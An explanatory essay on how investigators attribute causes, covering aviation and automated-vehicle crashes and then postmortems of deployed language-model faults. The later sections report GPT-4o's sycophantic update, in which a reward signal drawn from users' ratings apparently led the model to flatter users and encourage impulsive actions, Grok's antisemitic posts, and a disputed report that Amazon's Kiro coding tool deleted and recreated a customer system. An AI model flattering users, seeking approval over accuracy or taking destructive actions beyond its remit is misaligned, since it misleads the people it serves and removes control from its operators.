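4. For each controller, record its safety responsibilities, its unsafe actions, its mistaken beliefs and the context.
5. Look for missing feedback and poor coordination between controllers.

| Controller | Unsafe action | Mistaken belief | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight crew | Taxied to runway 26 instead of 22 | They were on runway 22 | Darkness, fatigue, an inaccurate chart |
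| Tower controller | Cleared the aircraft for take-off while it was at the wrong runway | It was at runway 22 | Working alone, tired |
| Comair | Did not give the crew a local notice that the airport had faxed | The tower's recorded broadcast would include it | In bankruptcy |
| Airport authority | Changed a taxiway with only minimal signs | Following FAA guidelines was safe enough | Had passed its last three inspections |
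| FAA air traffic management | Gave the rule requiring two controllers only verbally | The rule was clear | Limited budget |

What happened in one row helps explain what happened in another. Comair relied on the broadcast for local notices, but the tower left some out. FAA managers thought they had set a clear staffing rule, but the tower's managers took it as a preference. A list of contributing factors could include all of these without showing that each party depended on another.

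### Two analyses of one Google Maps incident

In *The Case of the Misnamed Cities*, a talk at SREcon in March, Barroso (2026) compared Google's original root cause analysis (RCA) of a Google Maps incident with a later CAST analysis. Google had imported city names from a US Census dataset that had passed its evaluation, and Indianapolis appeared on the map as "Indianapolis city (balance)". After users reported the names, staff corrected some by hand and then rolled back the dataset.

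The RCA found two root causes. The evaluation tool could not detect incorrect city names, and the import policy did not specify how to sample states for checking. Only six states contained misnamed cities, so even a random sample of ten states would have missed all six about 24% of the time. The RCA produced seven action items. Some targeted this error, such as flagging brackets and other special characters and checking prominent cities like Indianapolis. Others were broader, including an automatic block on publishing large datasets with naming problems and a team to review high-impact datasets.

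For the CAST analysis, Barroso mapped how the import team, the data specialists and the engineers controlled the database. The import team had not updated its policy to detect local problems because it believed the existing policy would find any problem. Its earlier datasets had been uniform across the country, and it had never imported city names from the Census. The engineers were slow to roll back the data because they believed a rollback was unnecessary. They did not know how large the problem was, and the division of responsibility between them and the import team was unclear. Barroso saw the growth of datasets as a factor in both problems, because it had weakened controls designed for smaller ones.

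The two analyses differ most clearly on the slow rollback. In an earlier version of the talk, *The Case of the Misnamed Cities* (2025), Barroso showed that the RCA listed "quick rollback" among the things that went well. A company that believed this would have had no reason to improve its rollback, and the RCA's improvement plan covered only evaluation and tooling. The CAST plan also covered incident response.

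Barroso concluded that CAST's recommendations were far better, and described RCA as purely technical and as treating symptoms. The seven action items don't fully support that description, since a review team is an organisational measure and a block on publication is a strong control. The comparison was also tilted towards CAST, because the CAST analysis came later and could build on the RCA, and because Barroso has applied Leveson's methods at Google for five years. Barroso said Google has used CAST on major incidents for three years, but gave no figures in the talk on whether incidents became rarer. The talk does show that a second analysis corrected a factual judgment in the first.

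### Do analysts agree?

*Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2018) compares four analyses of the sinking of the South Korean ferry Sewol. The two that used STAMP shared 65% of their causal factors, and the two that used AcciMap shared 38%. The overlap between the methods was as low as 8%. Some of that gap may reflect different vocabulary, but it also fits the earlier finding that the causes investigators identify reflect the assumptions of their model. In an earlier conference version, Filho, Jun and Waterson (2017) found that the recommendations reflected each analyst's focus and knowledge.

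These figures rest on one pair of analyses for each method. In a larger experiment, *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023), 30 people with safety-related jobs analysed a fatal collision between an Uber automated vehicle and a pedestrian. They received training, a description of the crash and lists of contributing factors, then spent an hour on each method. They repeated the analyses four weeks later. The researchers measured how many of the choices in one analysis also appeared in another.

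| | Assigning factors | Linking factors (AcciMap) or classifying them (CAST) |
|---|---|---|
| AcciMap, same analyst a month later | 76% | 36% |
| AcciMap, different analysts | 57% | 27% |
| CAST, same analyst a month later | 66% | 43% |
| CAST, different analysts | 61% | 56% |

The links in an AcciMap matter most here because each one is a claim that one factor influenced another. Analysts agreed fairly well on where a factor belonged but poorly on what it had affected, and most could not reproduce their own links a month later. Overall agreement between analysts, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.49 with CAST, 0.34 with a newer method called AcciNet and 0.31 with AcciMap. The researchers recommended CAST on this basis, although its score was well below the 0.8 or so that they treated as strong agreement.

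The recommendation needs some caution, since CAST may have done better partly because it left analysts less to decide. The CAST analysts assigned 17 factors within a ready-made diagram of the controls, while the AcciMap analysts drew their own links among 37 factors. In real investigations, analysts also have to find the factors, which gives them more to disagree about. But most participants were new to the methods and had only an hour, so experts with more time might agree more often.

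Agreement between analysts would not prove an analysis right, since they can share a mistake. Hulme and colleagues (2021), in *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, compared practitioners' results with an expert analysis and found that none of the three methods reached a satisfactory level of validity. This finding depends on the expert analysis being correct.

An hour per analysis is also far too little. The Comair analysis filled a thesis, and the Washington investigation took nearly a year from the collision to the vote. A team can complete the five whys without a diagram or statistics, which helps explain why people still use the method.

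### Hindsight and the stopping point

None of these methods removes hindsight. Many of the unsafe actions in the Comair analysis are omissions, such as the crew's failure to use the airport signs to confirm their position. Only someone who knows that the runway was wrong would single out that omission from everything else the crew did not do. According to the MIT slides, saying what people should have done does not explain why they acted as they did. The entries for beliefs and context are meant to supply that explanation, but the analyst reconstructs the crew's beliefs after the accident, and they are harder to verify than the route the plane taxied.

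Analysts still have to decide where to stop looking for causes. In a fault tree, they stop at whatever they treat as a basic event. In CAST, they add controllers until they think they have explained the inadequate controls. The Comair diagram ends at the FAA, and the analysis records budget constraints and the airline's bankruptcy as context. AcciMap has a row for government, which encourages analysts to look that far, but someone with an empty row to fill may include a factor that had little effect.

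Barroso gave six reasons why investigators stop at a particular event, and four of them match Rasmussen's stop-rule. The other two are that investigators cannot trace causes back through a person and that the answer is politically convenient. Barroso was criticizing RCA, but some of his reasons also apply to his own analysis. A changing environment is a familiar explanation for a software failure, and the unclear division of responsibility between the two teams must have had causes too.

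A chain of five whys doesn't show which branches the analyst left out, but a fault tree or control diagram at least shows where the analyst stopped. A reader of the Comair analysis can ask who set the tower's overtime budget, and a reader of the chatbot tree can ask why the document was stale.

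## How automated-vehicle crashes are attributed

The 30 analysts in the reliability experiment studied a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian on 18 March 2018. In the United States, several institutions may have to account for a crash like this, in different forms. The NTSB adopts a probable cause. A manufacturer that recalls a product describes a defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the vehicle-safety regulator. A jury in a damages case may have to divide the fault into percentages.

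### The Uber crash in Tempe

The vehicle was a Volvo XC90 with an automated driving system that Uber was still developing. The system did all the driving on a mapped route, and one operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to supervise it. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crosswalk. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

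| Seconds before impact | How the system classified Herzberg | Path it predicted | What else happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Radar detected her. The car was doing 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Stationary or along the next lane | |
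| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | The system planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Steering around her was no longer possible. Braking suppression began |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Suppression ended. An alert sounded |
| 0.02 | | | Vasquez began to steer. The car was doing 39 mph |

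The system predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the object's classification changed, as Herzberg's did repeatedly. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lanes. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk only by tracking an object it consistently classified as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

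Uber had also programmed a one-second delay, called action suppression, for emergencies that required hard braking (above about 0.7 g), because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The car gave the operator no alert when the delay began. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and begin to slow gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact.

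Uber disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between their commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its braking system switched on. The simulated car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy and found that a standard XC90 either stopped in time or slowed significantly.

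Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone. She had spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards it. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and respond in time.

The Board gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone had distracted her. It listed three failings by Uber as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture:

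- inadequate procedures for assessing risk
- ineffective oversight of operators
- a lack of adequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency of people to monitor a machine less carefully when it usually works

It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing.

This statement omits the changing classifications and the suppressed braking, although both are in the findings. The Board's analysis suggests they were left out because the Board expected a system under development to make mistakes, and so judged the danger by the safeguards Uber had provided against them. By that standard, it was normal for the system to misclassify something but not for the operator to be watching television.

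But the Board's findings weaken that contrast. It called the operator's prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and wrote that humans are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars and rarely reviewed video of the remaining one. If people in that seat predictably stop paying attention, Uber should have planned for an inattentive operator just as it should have planned for a software error.

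The three members who adopted this statement included Sumwalt, who had objected to the draft in the Frisco case, and Homendy, who later called human error a consequence and not a cause. Their six recommendations focused less on the operator than their finding of probable cause did, and all went to organisations: two to NHTSA, two to Arizona, one to an association of state motor-vehicle officials and one to Uber.

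### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) begins with the Tempe crash. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of an impact to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator can similarly protect an automated system by absorbing the moral and legal responsibility when the whole system fails. She defines the moral crumple zone as the misattribution of responsibility to a person who had only limited control over the system's behaviour.

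One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepted that the operators had made the accident worse. But the control room had no direct indicator of the level of cooling water in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which gave misleading information. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe that workers were trying to unclog when the accident began.

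The criminal proceedings after the Tempe crash fit the concept well in one respect, because the backup driver, Vasquez, was held criminally liable and Uber was not. Fortune (2019) reported that a county prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and recommended that police investigate Vasquez further. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. 12News reported that her lawyer told the court that the state, Uber, Vasquez and Herzberg all bore some responsibility, and said he didn't think anybody disputed it.

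The concept fits less well on the question of control. The operators at Three Mile Island were working from misleading instruments, but Vasquez had an unobstructed view, a steering wheel, a brake and probably enough time to react. Earlier in the trip she looked down for 26.5 seconds, which the NTSB described as deliberate. Investigators did not misattribute responsibility to her, but the criminal case arguably dealt with her conduct and left Uber's design of her job to the NTSB, which does not assign blame.

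Experiments suggest that ordinary people also tend to focus on the driver. Awad, Levine and Bonnefon (2020) asked participants to rate blame and causal responsibility in stories about a car that kills a pedestrian. In the main comparison, a human and a machine shared control of each car, one as the primary driver and the other as a secondary driver who could intervene. When the secondary driver wrongly swerved off a safe course, participants blamed that driver, whether human or machine. When the primary driver made a mistake and the secondary driver failed to correct it, as in Tempe, participants blamed the human more than the machine. The gap in the first study, with 786 participants, was 16.9 points on a 100-point scale.

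A machine that was the primary driver scored 68 when another machine was supposed to intervene and 57.2 when a human was, although it made the same mistake in both stories. The human's presence evidently reduced the machine's blame.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Across five studies, participants rated the human between 2.6 and 17.5 points higher when both drivers had made a mistake. The smallest gap came from the largest study, which had 2,000 participants. A later study, *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, is closer to Elish's argument. Its participants mainly blamed the driver even though they recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash.

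### The Cruise recall

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary. The taxi braked hard and moved to the right, but hit her at 18.6 mph, according to Smart Cities Dive. It stopped, then started moving again with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

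Five weeks later, Cruise filed a recall with NHTSA. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) places the defect in the Collision Detection Subsystem, the software that detects a collision and determines what the car does next. The software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision and made the car pull over instead of staying where it was. Cruise wrote that this could happen again if a car hit a pedestrian who was low on the ground in front of it. All 950 units with the software had the defect, and the remedy was an update.

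Cruise stated that with the update, the car "would have remained stationary" on 2 October. This but-for claim covers only the dragging, since both the human driver and the car would still have hit the woman.

The recall form has a separate space for the cause of the defect, where Cruise entered "NR", for "not reported". A company can therefore complete a recall report without explaining how the defect arose. This makes sense because a recall is meant to repair a particular set of products. The company has to establish which units are affected, when they behave dangerously and what will replace the faulty part. A regulator can then check whether all 950 units have the update and whether an updated car stays still in a simulation of the crash. A weak safety culture is not a vehicle part, so a company could not use these checks to show that it had fixed one.

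The form also favours conditions that the manufacturer can change, much as Collingwood's principle would predict. The human driver was a but-for cause of everything that followed, but Cruise could not change that driver's behaviour, and the report mentions the driver only in its account of events. The manufacturer also writes the description of its own defect. NHTSA condensed this description to one sentence in its public acknowledgement, stating that the subsystem might improperly cause the car to move to the side of the road after a crash.

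NHTSA had received two reports of Cruise vehicles in crashes involving pedestrians and had found two public reports of them encroaching on people in crosswalks. It was therefore investigating the wider question of whether the cars exercised appropriate caution around pedestrians, and an update to what they do after a collision could not resolve that question.

Cruise also hired the engineering firm Exponent to analyse the technical root cause. Carrier Management (2024) reported that Exponent found the car failed to stay stationary because its system had not detected the woman's location, had misjudged which part of the car hit her, and had been wrong about the car's own position. The defect description includes only the error about the impact. The other two errors may have contributed to it, and the update may have corrected them too, but this is hard to check from the published analysis.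 Stanford CIS (2024), a law school centre for internet research, noted that the analysis was heavily redacted and that Exponent was known for working with defendants.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel reviewed Cruise's conduct after the crash. It described how executives had taken an adversarial approach to regulators, and General Motors blamed poor leadership, according to Bloomberg's *GM's Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess in Bid to Resume Rides* (2024). The most serious complaint was that Cruise had not disclosed, at a meeting the morning after the crash, that the car had dragged the woman. California's Department of Motor Vehicles gave this as one reason for suspending the company's driverless permits on 24 October. On the recall form, Cruise's entry for the day of the meeting mentions only that it met the department and other officials "to discuss the incident".

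The failure to disclose happened the day after the woman was injured, so it could not have caused her injuries. It was a cause of the suspension, which is a separate failure with its own conditions. Cruise's chief executive also resigned, and the company dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). It is easy to merge the two failures and blame the dragging of the pedestrian on bad leadership. Luu, who wrote notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, read five news stories about it and suspected that four were written by people who had not read the report itself.

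Leadership might still have contributed to the software defect, for example through poor testing. But a recall form does not require a company to explain why its tests missed a defect, and Quinn Emanuel's task was to review the events of 2 October and Cruise's dealings with regulators and the media. In the Tempe investigation, the equivalent question led the NTSB to Uber's safety culture.

### Benavides v. Tesla

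On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot. This driver-assistance system steers and controls speed but needs the driver's supervision. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at more than 60 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. According to Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, a summary for law students, Autopilot had detected the stop sign, the parked car and one of the pedestrians.

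In 2025 a federal jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. This is comparative fault, a rule under which a jury divides responsibility among the people and companies whose conduct contributed to the harm. In Florida a defendant generally pays only its own share of the compensation. The jury valued the harm at about $129 million, so Tesla's share was

0.33 × $129 million ≈ $43 million.

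The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, which brought the total to $243 million.

The formal measures of responsibility would not produce this split. If the crash required both McGee's inattention and a flaw in Tesla's product, these measures would assign equal responsibility to both. A jury can also consider how badly each party behaved.

In both this crash and the one in Tempe, the driver was distracted by a phone and the company relied on the driver to supervise. The NTSB named the driver in the probable cause and the company among the contributing factors, but did not say how much weight either deserved. The jury assigned a figure to each but gave no reasons for its figures. The NTSB published 19 findings to support its statement, so readers can dispute its reasoning.

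Awad and colleagues had warned that juries might under-react to the faults of automated cars, and that federal rules might be needed instead. The 67–33 split is consistent with their finding that people tend to blame the driver more. The punitive award does not look like an under-reaction, though one verdict is little evidence either way. The jurors also sat through a trial, while the participants in the experiments read a short story.

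Tesla appealed after the trial judge, Beth Bloom, upheld the judgment on 20 February 2026. In July, Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) supported the appeal, arguing that the punitive award had no legal basis and stressing that the jury had found the driver "primarily responsible". This objection is weak, because punitive damages punish a defendant's conduct, while the percentages of fault determine each party's share of the compensation. A company with a third of the fault may still have behaved badly enough to deserve punishment. The foundation's other argument, that Tesla did nothing reprehensible, is relevant because it concerns the company's conduct.

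The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, challenged the verdict more broadly, urging the appeals court not to impose a duty on carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. This objection bears on causal selection because dozens of missing features might each have stopped McGee's car, and the court needs a norm to decide which omissions count against Tesla. The court could use the industry's usual practice, but that would excuse a carmaker whenever its competitors had left out the same safeguard. It could instead ask what a reasonably safe design requires, though carmakers would then be less certain about what they have to build. The appeal was still pending before the Eleventh Circuit in August 2026.

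## Finding the causes of faults in deployed language models

The NTSB established how Uber's software had classified Elaine Herzberg at each moment before the Tempe crash. Engineers investigating a deployed language model seldom have such a clear record of one event. They often start with users' complaints that the answers have got worse, and these complaints look much like the ones users make all the time.

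### The working procedure

Engineers search for the cause in roughly these steps:

1. Define the symptom and measure how often it occurs.
2. Save examples and logs, with the exact versions of the model, its instructions and the software that runs it.
3. Reproduce the fault.
4. List everything that changed before it began.
5. Undo the changes one at a time, either by restoring an earlier version (a rollback) or by removing one element, such as a line of instructions, to see what difference it makes (an ablation).
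6. Test the changes in combination.
7. Confirm the repair by repeating the original measurement.

If the fault is harming users, engineers may roll everything back first and look for the cause afterwards.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, point out that incident reports rarely include the number of times a system was used, which is needed to calculate its failure rate. They also want engineers to document every change to a prompt, model or tool and retest whatever it affects, because earlier test results may no longer apply.

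Flight 501's software failed in the same way whenever investigators gave it the same input. A language model is less consistent because it normally picks each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random. Suppose a fault affects 0.8% of requests, each independently. An engineer would need about 373 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it once, since 0.992³⁷³ ≈ 0.05. Confirming a repair is just as slow, because even if the fault were still there, the model would have about a 45% chance of giving a hundred good answers in a row.

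Evaluations, the sets of scored tasks that developers use to test models, are also noisy. If a model passes 70% of tasks, two runs of the same version on separate sets of 500 tasks will differ by 3 percentage points or more about 30% of the time. Using the same tasks for both runs reduces the noise but does not remove it. Privacy rules can also make a fault harder to trace, because engineers may not be allowed to read the conversation that contains a bad answer. The server often records no error for such an answer, whereas ordinary software usually leaves an error code when it crashes.

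Simultaneous changes cause trouble because the result of a test depends on where the engineer starts. For two changes, A and B:

| | Add one change to the old version | Remove one change from the new version |
|---|---|---|
| The fault needs both A and B | The fault never appears | Removing either one stops it |
| Either A or B is enough | Either one produces it | The fault remains |

An engineer who used only one of these methods could wrongly conclude that neither change contributed to the fault when both did. Testing every combination of changes avoids this mistake, but with ten changes there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions to test.

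Starting from a list of changes also biases the investigation toward abnormal conditions. A weakness that was there all along won't be on the list, even if the fault could not have happened without it.

### Three overlapping bugs at Anthropic

In August 2025, users complained that Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, was giving worse answers. The company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributed the problem to three bugs in the systems that run the models.

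| Bug | What went wrong | Models affected | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | Some requests went to servers configured for much longer inputs | Sonnet 4, from 5 August | Corrected the routing, starting on 4 September |
| Corrupted output | A misconfiguration made unlikely tokens probable, such as Thai characters in an English answer | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, 25–28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August–2 September | Rolled back on 2 September |
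| Faulty token selection | A compiler bug could drop the most probable token | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4, from late August | Rolled back on Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and on Opus 3 on 12 September, then on Sonnet 4 as a precaution |

The misrouting at first affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, which unintentionally sent more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests were misrouted. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

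These figures help explain why the complaints seemed contradictory. Routing was "sticky", so if a user's first message reached the wrong server, the follow-up messages would probably go there too. That user could get repeated poor responses while a colleague noticed nothing. Customers who reached Claude through other companies' clouds were much less exposed. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Meanwhile, the other two bugs were producing different symptoms in different models.

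The fault that corrupted output had the most distinctive symptom, and engineers rolled back the change responsible eight days after deploying it. The token-selection bug took longer to isolate, partly because an earlier workaround had hidden it. In December 2024, engineers had noticed that the software on Google's TPU chips sometimes dropped the most probable token when randomness was turned off, and they added the workaround. In August 2025, they traced the problem to a mismatch in numerical precision. Some calculations used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they gave different results for which token was most probable. The engineers corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the root cause.

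But the workaround had also been masking a fault in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. With certain configurations and numbers of simultaneous requests, this method sometimes returned completely wrong results. Whether the fault appeared depended on which operations ran before or after the method, and even on whether debugging tools were on. Engineers eventually reproduced it in a short piece of code that gave correct results on an ordinary processor and wrong ones on a TPU. As with the Therac-25's microswitch, they had mistaken one real defect for the whole problem, and this time the diagnosis led them to remove a workaround that had been protecting the system.

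The evidence for the token-selection bug varies by model. Anthropic confirmed the bug on Haiku 3.5, had user reports consistent with it on Opus 3, and could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4. The company had sounded more certain on its incident page, *Model output quality* (2025). On 9 September it listed the token-selection and misrouting bugs as resolved and named Sonnet 4 among the models affected by the first. However, the misrouting fix did not finish reaching Anthropic's own platform until 16 September. The company also did not mention the corrupted output, whose cause it had already rolled back.

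Anthropic acknowledged that its evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. The company wrote that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. Finding three bugs makes that claim more plausible but does not prove it, and outsiders cannot check it.

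### The Claude Code complaints of 2026

Anthropic reported a similar pattern in April 2026. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a month of complaints to three changes, this time mostly in the coding tool. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium so that answers would come faster. On 26 March it introduced a feature that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning when a user returned after more than an hour. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more, and text between tool calls to 25 words.

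The lower reasoning setting worked as designed, and Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April because users preferred it. Whether lowering the default was a fault depends on what users were entitled to expect, which cannot be determined by an ablation.

A bug made the deletion feature clear old reasoning on every later turn instead of just once, so Claude had less and less record of why it had chosen its earlier steps. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other, a change to how the tool displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week. An engineer who lists only the changes that might have caused a fault will overlook changes like these, which made the fault harder to reproduce.

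The length limit had passed several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, engineers used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the instructions to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop with the limit in place. If a team runs enough evaluations, one will probably show a drop by chance, but this drop appeared with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which makes chance a weaker explanation. Anthropic wrote that the line had caused harm "in combination with other prompt changes", but didn't identify those changes. Removing the line was a sensible repair, but the published result can't show whether it would have been harmless alongside different instructions.

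### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model its chatbot ChatGPT then used. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. In response, OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday the 27th and on Monday began a full rollback that took about a day.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave essentially one cause, too much focus on short-term feedback. A few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) described a combination of changes. Developers refine a model like GPT-4o through reinforcement learning, in which they score its answers with several reward signals and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to the use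 of memory. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

OpenAI called this an "early assessment" and wrote that each change "may have" played a part. It was right to be cautious, because the rollback is good evidence that the update as a whole caused the problem but doesn't show how much each change contributed. Engineers can delete a line of instructions and retest within hours, but removing a reward signal means training the model again. Testing every combination of even the three changes OpenAI named would take 2³ = 8 versions of the model, and OpenAI published no such comparison.

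OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who received the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose to release the update because of the users' response, and later called this "the wrong call".

The A/B test was weaker protection than it appeared because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of approval that the new reward signal had trained the model to seek. Reviewers have the same problem when they check a chatbot's answers against the outdated document the chatbot used. Adding more users to the test would have made the results more precise but would not have fixed this problem.

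The testers' doubts are harder to assess in hindsight. They had not identified sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. Testers may also feel uneasy about updates that turn out well, and OpenAI did not report how often that happens. Its promise to block releases over such concerns, even when an update's metrics are good, could therefore prevent another similar mistake or delay many harmless updates.

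Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, had complained of declining quality. Tibo (2025) reported in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that the team had found no large issue that would explain a consistent decline. The team blamed a mixture of shifts in behaviour and smaller faults.

OpenAI found a specific source for a stranger fault, its models' habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins too often. Engineers noticed that the habit was especially common in answers to users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reports that they traced it to a reward signal that had favoured answers containing such creatures, and found that it had spread beyond that personality. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, and its *Where the goblins came from* links that step to a drop in mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4. But removing the source does not repair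 a model that has already learned the habit. GPT-5.5 never had the personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, because its training had started before OpenAI found the cause.

### What xAI's account of Grok establishes

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised later that week and blamed a single update. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes much of the apology, and a private web page, *Groks instructies*, reproduces more of it.

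According to xAI, a software change at about 11 pm on 7 July added eleven outdated instructions to Grok's usual ones. Engineers ran ablations and identified three "operative lines". These told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. xAI disabled the bot at 3:13 pm on 8 July. It then deleted the added instructions and replayed the posts that had triggered the faulty replies to confirm the fix.

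Ablation and replay are good methods, and they test but-for claims more directly than the methods available to most accident investigators, but xAI published no results from them. It did not report how often Grok produced hateful replies with all eleven lines, how often it did so without each of the three, or how many threads it replayed. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the failure needed all three lines or whether one was enough. The timing doesn't show which either, because the posts stopped when xAI switched the bot off.

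xAI also wrote that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". The model may well have been the same on 8 July as the day before, but an unchanged condition can still be necessary. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quoted an objection from Ian Bicking that a small change to the instructions cannot push other models into racism and Nazism. If that is right, the same eleven lines would have done far less damage in a different model, and Grok's own training passes the but-for test too. Researchers could check by giving the lines and the original posts to several models. Musk himself undercut the company's position on 12 July. In a post quoted by Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025), he complained that there was "too much garbage" at the level of the foundation model for him to solve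 the problem through instructions.

Another possible cause dates from a few days before the update. PolitiFact reported that over the 4 July weekend, xAI had changed Grok's public instructions to tell it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*, xAI removed that instruction from Grok 3 after the antisemitic posts. xAI also wrote that it had "refactored the entire system". Because xAI made so many changes together, nobody could tell from Grok's later behaviour which one mattered.

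The New York Times tested, from outside xAI, how successive instructions affected Grok's answers. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that by 11 July xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, though Grok still leaned left on social topics. This supports xAI's general claim that a few lines can alter what Grok writes, but it is much weaker evidence that a few lines could make any model praise Hitler. Willison also found that the line about offending people did not appear in the history of xAI's published instructions. Its absence is consistent with xAI's account that other code inserted outdated text, but it meant outsiders could not use the published history to confirm that account.

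Within days the name reappeared for a different reason. Citing another xAI statement, Willison reported that when users asked Grok 4, a newer model, for its surname, it searched the web, found the "MechaHitler" meme and gave that as the answer. Deleting the three lines could not have prevented this. xAI's account supports at most the claim that those lines were necessary for the July posts, given the model and the users' posts it was answering.

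### The AWS outage

In February 2026 Amazon disputed a Financial Times report about an outage at its cloud business, AWS. According to The Decoder's summary, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the newspaper's four unnamed sources said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes that interrupted a system for 13 hours.

Amazon confirmed that one service, a tool for tracking cloud costs, was interrupted in one of its 39 regions in December 2025. It attributed the interruption to "user error", specifically a misconfigured access role, and "not AI". It denied that a second outage happened. Its statement does not describe what Kiro did, so the newspaper's account of Kiro's decision remains unconfirmed.

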